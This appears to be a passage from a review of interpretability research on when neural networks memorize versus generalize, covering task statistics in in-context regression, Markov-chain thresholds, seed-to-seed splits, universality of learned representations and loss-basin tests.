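To test the theory on networks that can learn their own features, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks in eight dimensions. They gave every list a mean of exactly zero and equal variance in all directions, but varied the higher-order statistics. For some lists, they used 128 vectors and their negatives, which removes all odd-order statistics, and optimized the vectors to reduce or remove the fourth-order statistics.

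| List of 256 tasks | Overall size of the fourth-order statistics | Result over 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mean and variance corrected | 5.2 to 5.7 | Approaches ridge, then memorizes |
| Symmetric, with reduced fourth-order statistics | 2.4 | Approaches ridge and memorizes later |
| Symmetric, with almost no fourth-order statistics | At most 0.002 | Approaches ridge and stays there |

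The number of tasks, the network and the training method were the same throughout, so none of them can explain the differences. Capacity is a particularly poor explanation, because a list of 128 vectors and their negatives needs only half as much storage as 256 independent vectors, but the transformers memorized it later or not at all. A measure of complexity based only on the length of the list can't explain this either.

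The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of fourth-order statistics. The random list isn't symmetric, so it has third-order statistics that the symmetric lists lack, and the optimization penalized sixth-order statistics as well. Comparing the two symmetric lists is cleaner, because both lack odd-order statistics and were optimized with the same kind of penalty. The third result covers only about 19 million sequences, and the theory predicts that this network would also memorize eventually, because higher-order statistics remain in any finite list.

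### How Gaussian the tasks are

From these experiments, Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian (normally distributed) the training tasks are, not on how many there are. On this view, adding random tasks helps because it makes the set of tasks more Gaussian. The random deviations in each of the set's statistics shrink as one over the square root of the number of tasks, so they are about eight times smaller with 16,384 tasks than with 256.

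This usefully corrects experiments that vary only the number of tasks, because the statistics change along with the number. But the transformer experiment only changes the statistics while keeping the number fixed. Showing that the number doesn't matter would also require changing the number while keeping the statistics fixed.

The number of tasks also limits which statistics a list can have. If two slopes have a mean of zero and a variance of one, they must be +1 and −1, so their fourth-order statistic is always −2. Bringing it to zero requires more tasks. The claim is therefore best understood as one about random lists of tasks: at a given length, some lists teach a transformer to generalize for much longer than others.

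It also depends on where the new tasks come from. A Gaussian list is ideal here because the new tasks are Gaussian and ridge regression is the best predictor for them. If the new tasks followed another distribution, matching that distribution would presumably matter instead.

### Different explanations for different switches

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different switches. The table lists the explanation with the best support in each case.

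| Switch | Best-supported explanation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copying or memorizing item–label pairs | Speed | Doesn't explain all cases of fading |
| First Markov-chain threshold | Speed | One of the two interventions may also have made memorization more accurate |
| Second Markov-chain threshold | Capacity | The threshold is an extrapolation |
| Start of memorization in regression | Underfitting or complexity | The transformers with altered statistics had only one list length |
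| Grokking on modular addition | Efficiency of the weights, together with speed | Grokking can occur without weight decay |

None of the four explanations fits question formation well, because neither grammar rule memorizes the training questions.

Some of the explanations may also be compatible because they describe different levels. A complexity formula can describe how long memorization takes without showing which part of the network delays it. In regression, the higher-degree terms may make the memorizing solution complex, and the time needed to learn them may make it slow. The capacity explanation is more distinct, because it implies that no amount of extra training would be enough for memorization.

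### Do polynomials conflict with circuits?

Gibson and colleagues found separate circuits for memorizing and generalizing on Markov chains, while Turnbull and Simon say that a generalizing network needs no second solution. The two results don't contradict each other, partly because they concern different tasks. Turnbull and Simon limit their analysis to linear regression with normally distributed inputs. They also describe the function a network computes, whereas Gibson and colleagues trace the parts that compute it. Even in regression, a transformer might use one circuit for the low-degree terms and another for the rest.

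Results on Markov chains are evidence against underfitting as the general explanation of generalization in context. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains learned to memorize with pairs without first forming an induction head. If generalizing from pairs were an unfinished form of memorizing with pairs, we would expect these networks to generalize from pairs before they memorized.

The first threshold is probably close to one chain per dimension only by coincidence. A ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities, so 94 chains is near the ratio at which linear attention begins to generalize on regression. That similarity suggests a statistical cause, but Gibson and colleagues raised the threshold well above 94 chains without changing how the chains were distributed.

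A similar intervention could distinguish between the explanations for regression. One would find the parts of a transformer that produce its ridge-like predictions on 256 tasks, then reduce only their gradients tenfold. If ridge is an early stage of memorization, slowing it should delay memorization too. If a separate circuit memorizes, that circuit should gain an advantage over the slowed parts, and the network might skip the ridge stage. Memorization could also be delayed if two distinct solutions shared the slowed parts, so one would need to ablate those parts after memorization and check whether the memorized predictions still depend on them.

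The reverse experiment would test underfitting on Markov chains by keeping the number of chains fixed and choosing lists whose low-order statistics match those of the full distribution more and more closely. If the generalizing period became much longer, as it did for the 256 regression tasks, the statistics would matter even in a network with separate circuits. If the period hardly changed, the polynomial account would probably be specific to regression.

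## Whether networks trained from different seeds agree

The explanations of the switching point describe what a typical network learns, but individual networks can differ. Two networks can agree in three ways. They agree in behaviour if they give the same outputs, including on inputs unlike the training data. They agree in their circuits if corresponding parts do the same job. They agree in their weights if both lie in the same region of weight space, with no barrier of higher loss between them.

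A network that computes |x| with two hidden units illustrates the difference. Each unit multiplies x by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs.

| Network | Weight of unit 1 | Weight of unit 2 | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

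Networks A and B behave identically and use the same circuit, with the units in the opposite order. But averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs 0, so someone who compared only the weights might conclude that A and B had learned different things. The clock and pizza networks are also equally accurate on modular addition, but they use different circuits.

### Each seed has its own threshold

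For each of 16 seeds, Gibson and colleagues used a binary search to find the first Markov-chain threshold, the number of chains at which an induction head began to form.

The threshold differed between seeds. When the researchers aligned the results from each seed at its threshold, the highest induction-head attention reached in training rose steeply from low to high, with few values in between. The lowest loss on new chains dropped sharply at the same point, so attention and behaviour divided the networks in the same way. Neither measurement shows whether the networks on one side of the threshold are wired alike in every detail.

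Suppose five seeds switch from memorizing to forming an induction head at 85, 90, 94, 99 and 106 chains (invented numbers). With 80 chains, all five networks memorize. With 95, three form an induction head and two memorize, and with 110, all five form one. The average over the seeds rises gradually with the number of chains, even though each seed switches sharply.

Gibson and colleagues also trained networks from 64 seeds on 94 chains, close to the typical threshold. Some formed an induction head early, and the others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. That is five times as long as the period used to locate the threshold, so a small difference in timing can't explain the split. By contrast, the small image networks that Singh and colleagues trained from different seeds went through the same strategies at different times.

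### Outcomes with two peaks

Splits between seeds also occur on other tasks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks from 80 to 250 seeds per setting and looked at the whole distribution of results instead of the average. In one experiment, they trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the 200 seeds formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

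Networks with a single layer never succeeded, although they were perfect at the lengths they had trained on. The successful cluster appeared abruptly at three layers or, in a separate series that varied width, at two attention heads per layer. After that, the share of successful seeds grew gradually with size.

This bears on a debate about *emergence*, the sudden appearance of an ability in larger models. In an invented example, a successful network scores 100% and a failed one 0%:

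| Network size | Share of seeds that succeed | Average accuracy | Most common accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 100% |

A fifth of the seeds learn the ability at size 1. But a researcher who trains only one network of each size will probably see a sudden jump and may wrongly conclude that the ability requires a larger network.

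Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in language models. They replaced the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then continued training it on news text mixed with exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the data was exam questions, most of the models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, one cluster still failed and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four answers. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

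With 10% exam questions, models three times as large did not split into two clusters. They also trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not be the only reason. The smaller models' two clusters differ mainly in whether the models had learned to answer in the right format. The researchers did not look for the circuits responsible.

On question formation, more capacity had the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues trained networks on data in which 90% of the rule-inducing sentences favoured the hierarchical rule. With three layers, the networks' accuracies on the unambiguous sentences formed a single cluster around 70%. With six layers, most networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the larger networks applied a rule consistently, but which rule depended on the seed. Even when all the rule-inducing sentences favoured the hierarchical rule, some networks learned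 the linear one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the sentences may not have been diverse enough.

The researchers also found two peaks when they measured loss on the unambiguous questions instead of accuracy, and a statistical test confirmed them, so the clusters do not come only from scoring by accuracy. Loss on the exam questions also had two peaks, but loss on the language models' training data had a single smooth peak. Similar training loss is therefore weak evidence that networks have learned the same thing.

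### The same algorithm built from different parts

Whether two circuits agree also depends on how much detail we describe them in. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong universality from weak universality. *Strong universality* means all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. *Weak universality* means the networks follow common principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

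They tested both on tables like those in the grokking experiments. In one table, the inputs are two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and the answer is the single reordering with the same effect as doing one after the other. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network solves this as follows:

1. It looks up a matrix for each of the two reorderings.
2. It multiplies the matrices, which gives the matrix of the correct answer.
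3. It multiplies the result by the inverse matrix of every candidate answer and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is the candidate's score. For the correct candidate the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible sum.

A *representation* is a set of matrices that multiply in the same way as the reorderings combine. The trigonometric method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices rotate points on a circle and each frequency is a separate representation.

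For five objects, a network can use any of several representations. The simplest is the *sign*, a single number that is 1 if a reordering takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The *standard* representation uses 4-by-4 matrices. Its score for a candidate answer is one less than the number of objects that stay in place under the reordering that turns the candidate into the correct answer. A third multiplies the standard matrices by the sign.

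| What separates the candidate from the correct answer | Sign | Standard | Standard times sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A swap of two objects | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| A rotation of three objects | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sign alone can't identify the answer, because 60 of the 120 candidates score 1. Either of the other two representations can identify it alone, and a network can also add the scores of several representations.

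Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 seeds of a small feedforward network on this table. The most common combination was the sign and the standard representation, but some networks used others, and some used more than two. None learned the largest representation, which uses 6-by-6 matrices. The order in which the representations appeared during training also varied.

No simple rule predicted which representations a network learned. The networks learned the standard representation more often than its product with the sign, although both use matrices of the same size. If efficiency alone decided between generalizing circuits, we would expect the product to be more common, because it separates the correct answer from the best wrong one by 3 points instead of 2. Chughtai and colleagues confirm that the product performs better for the same total size of weights. The standard representation may be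 easier to learn, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The general algorithm recurred much more widely. Chughtai and colleagues trained a feedforward network and a transformer on each of seven tables, including modular addition and the symmetries of polygons, using four seeds for each architecture. In all the networks, the expected matrices accounted for nearly everything in the input and output weights, and removing the corresponding signals destroyed performance. Transformers consistently used fewer representations than feedforward networks, despite having more parameters.

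They conclude that the results support weak universality and count against strong universality. Their claim that the networks share a common algorithm still depends on how they interpret the networks, and the enumeration of explanations for XOR showed that a rival explanation can pass the same kind of test.

### Testing whether two networks share a basin

To test whether two networks lie in the same region of weight space, researchers can average their weights and measure the loss of the result. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two sets of weights and *L* is the loss, then

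barrier = L((w₁ + w₂)/2) − (L(w₁) + L(w₂))/2.

A barrier near zero suggests that the loss stays low along the straight line between the networks. They then have *linear mode connectivity*, meaning they share a loss basin. For the two |x| networks, suppose x is standard normal and the loss is squared error. Each network has a loss of 0. Averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs 0, so its loss is the mean of x², which is 1, and the barrier is 1.

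Raventós and colleagues used this test on the smaller of their regression networks. For each number of training tasks, they trained four networks on different random lists of tasks, and they trained four more on unlimited tasks. They measured the barrier for all 16 pairs with one network from each group, using the loss on the finite list. Barriers between pairs of networks trained on unlimited tasks served as a baseline.

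The barriers were large with fewer than about 2¹³ (8,192) tasks. With about that many or more, the barriers were small and the weights of the two groups were closer together. The networks trained on many tasks had therefore reached much the same solution as those trained on unlimited tasks.

This result provides little evidence about whether networks trained from different seeds agree, because all the networks started from the same weights and received the same inputs and noise. Only the task vectors differed. Networks that start from the same weights are more likely to end in the same basin and less likely to have their units reordered, as in the |x| example. The BERT networks whose basins matched their reliance on a shortcut also started from the same pretrained weights. Networks with different initial weights might show large barriers even if they had learned the same algorithm.

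The barrier also persists past the point where the behaviour changes. This network's threshold lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, but the barriers stayed large up to about 2¹³ tasks. Some networks can therefore be on the generalizing side of the threshold without sharing a basin with those trained on unlimited tasks.

### How many seeds are enough

Many studies of circuits use only a handful of seeds. If a share *p* of seeds learns one algorithm and the rest learn another, the probability that *n* independent seeds all agree is

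pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10% of seeds learn a different algorithm from the rest, the probability that five seeds all agree is 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ ≈ 59%. If seeds split evenly between two algorithms, the probability is 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 6%.

| Number of seeds | All agree if 1% differ | All agree if 10% differ | All agree at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 82% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 6% |
| 16 | 85% | 19% | 0.003% |
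| 29 | 75% | 5% | practically 0% |

Five seeds are usually enough to notice an even split but not to rule out a substantial minority that differs. A 95% chance of seeing at least one exception requires 29 seeds if 10% of networks differ, and 299 if 1% differ.

In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), Wang, Baker and colleagues compared four seeds of a language model with 3 million parameters and two attention layers. For each of the 16 attention heads, they measured how small changes to the head's weights affected the prediction of particular tokens. This gives each token in its context a profile of 16 numbers, and tokens that depend on the heads in similar ways have similar profiles.

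They mapped these profiles for each model at several points in training. The same kinds of token ended up in the same parts of the map with all four seeds. Despite some differences, the maps also developed in much the same way. For example, tokens that complete a repeated phrase separated from the others as the induction heads formed.

This is evidence that more than one circuit can recur in language models, since the maps cover many kinds of token. But even if one seed in ten developed differently, four seeds would all agree about 66% of the time. The models also shared their training data and their *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens. The maps prominently featured a separate group of spaces and line breaks. Wang and colleagues attribute the group's importance partly to the tokenizer, which often makes a space its own token. Training more seeds with the same tokenizer could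 not show whether this group would also form with one that attaches spaces to words.

### Does recurrence end where the regime ends?

The claim that circuits recur across seeds only within one regime is partly true by definition, because a regime ends where the algorithm changes. To test the claim, we have to define the regime in some other way, for example by whether networks succeed on new tasks. We can then check whether the circuits agree inside the regime and differ outside it.

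The Markov chain results support the claim. Someone who trained networks from a thousand seeds on only 30 chains, well below the first threshold, could conclude that these networks solve Markov chains without induction heads. Similarly, when Qin and colleagues trained networks from 50 seeds without centre-embedded statements, none learned the hierarchical rule.

But parts of a circuit can recur across regimes. In the Markov-chain networks, both circuits that use pairs begin with a head that attends to the previous state, although one circuit memorizes and the other generalizes. The task recognition head can also either memorize or generalize. In the small image networks, the same second-layer heads were used first for in-context learning and then for the strategy that replaced it. If researchers find one of these parts in every network they examine, the part may be universal, but they still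 wouldn't know which algorithm the networks use.

Chughtai and colleagues' results on different tables also show that networks can learn the same algorithm for different tasks. All of these networks had generalized, though, so the experiment did not compare networks that memorized with networks that generalized.

Networks trained from different seeds can also differ when the data are the same and far from any known threshold. Networks that solve the same table can use different representations, and in the three-layer transformers of Musat and colleagues, the induction head could form in different pairs of layers. These networks still share a general method. Zhao and colleagues found a stronger disagreement in question-formation networks, some of which learned the wrong rule even when all the rule-inducing sentences favoured the right one.

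It seems better to describe each data setting by the share of seeds that learn each algorithm, and to speak of a regime only where nearly all seeds learn the same one. The alternative is to treat a split between seeds as a sign that the data lie at the edge of a regime. But this mixture can't go beyond 100%, so that network would then have no setting safely inside the hierarchical regime. Any counterexample to the claim could also be dismissed as an edge case.

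With that change, the claim holds fairly well for complete algorithms in the systems where researchers have varied the data. It is too strong for individual parts, which can remain after the algorithm changes. It also doesn't guarantee that networks agree in detail, because networks in the same regime can still implement the same algorithm differently.

### What to vary besides the seed

A study of whether an algorithm recurs across seeds should first state what the seeds change. Wang and colleagues varied both the initial weights and the order of the data. Raventós and colleagues varied only the list of tasks. In the Qwen experiments, the randomness came from the replaced layers, while the other layers kept their pretrained weights. Agreement under one of these kinds of variation does not imply agreement under the others.

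Experiments should vary more than the amount of training data. When the tasks can be counted, experiments should change both the number of tasks and their statistics, because Turnbull and Simon's transformers memorized one list of 256 regression tasks but not another. For text, experiments could change the mixture of sources or the tokenizer.

Researchers who can train only a limited number of networks have to choose how many seeds to run at each data setting. If 5% of seeds differ from the rest, sixty runs at one setting would have a 95% chance of including an exception, but they could not reveal a threshold. Five seeds at each of twelve settings could reveal one, because near an even split at least one of the five would disagree with the others about 94% of the time. Researchers could then train many more seeds at the settings where the first five disagreed, and a few more elsewhere to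 look for rare exceptions.

Networks should also be compared after different lengths of training, because a solution found early may not last. Saving the networks at many points would show whether those trained from different seeds learn different algorithms or go through the same sequence at different speeds.

Larger networks trained from different seeds were more alike in the exam-question experiment but less alike in question formation. Park and colleagues also found that widening their Markov-chain networks moved the threshold. Two networks of different widths could therefore learn different algorithms from the same 500 chains, even if every seed gave the same result at each width.
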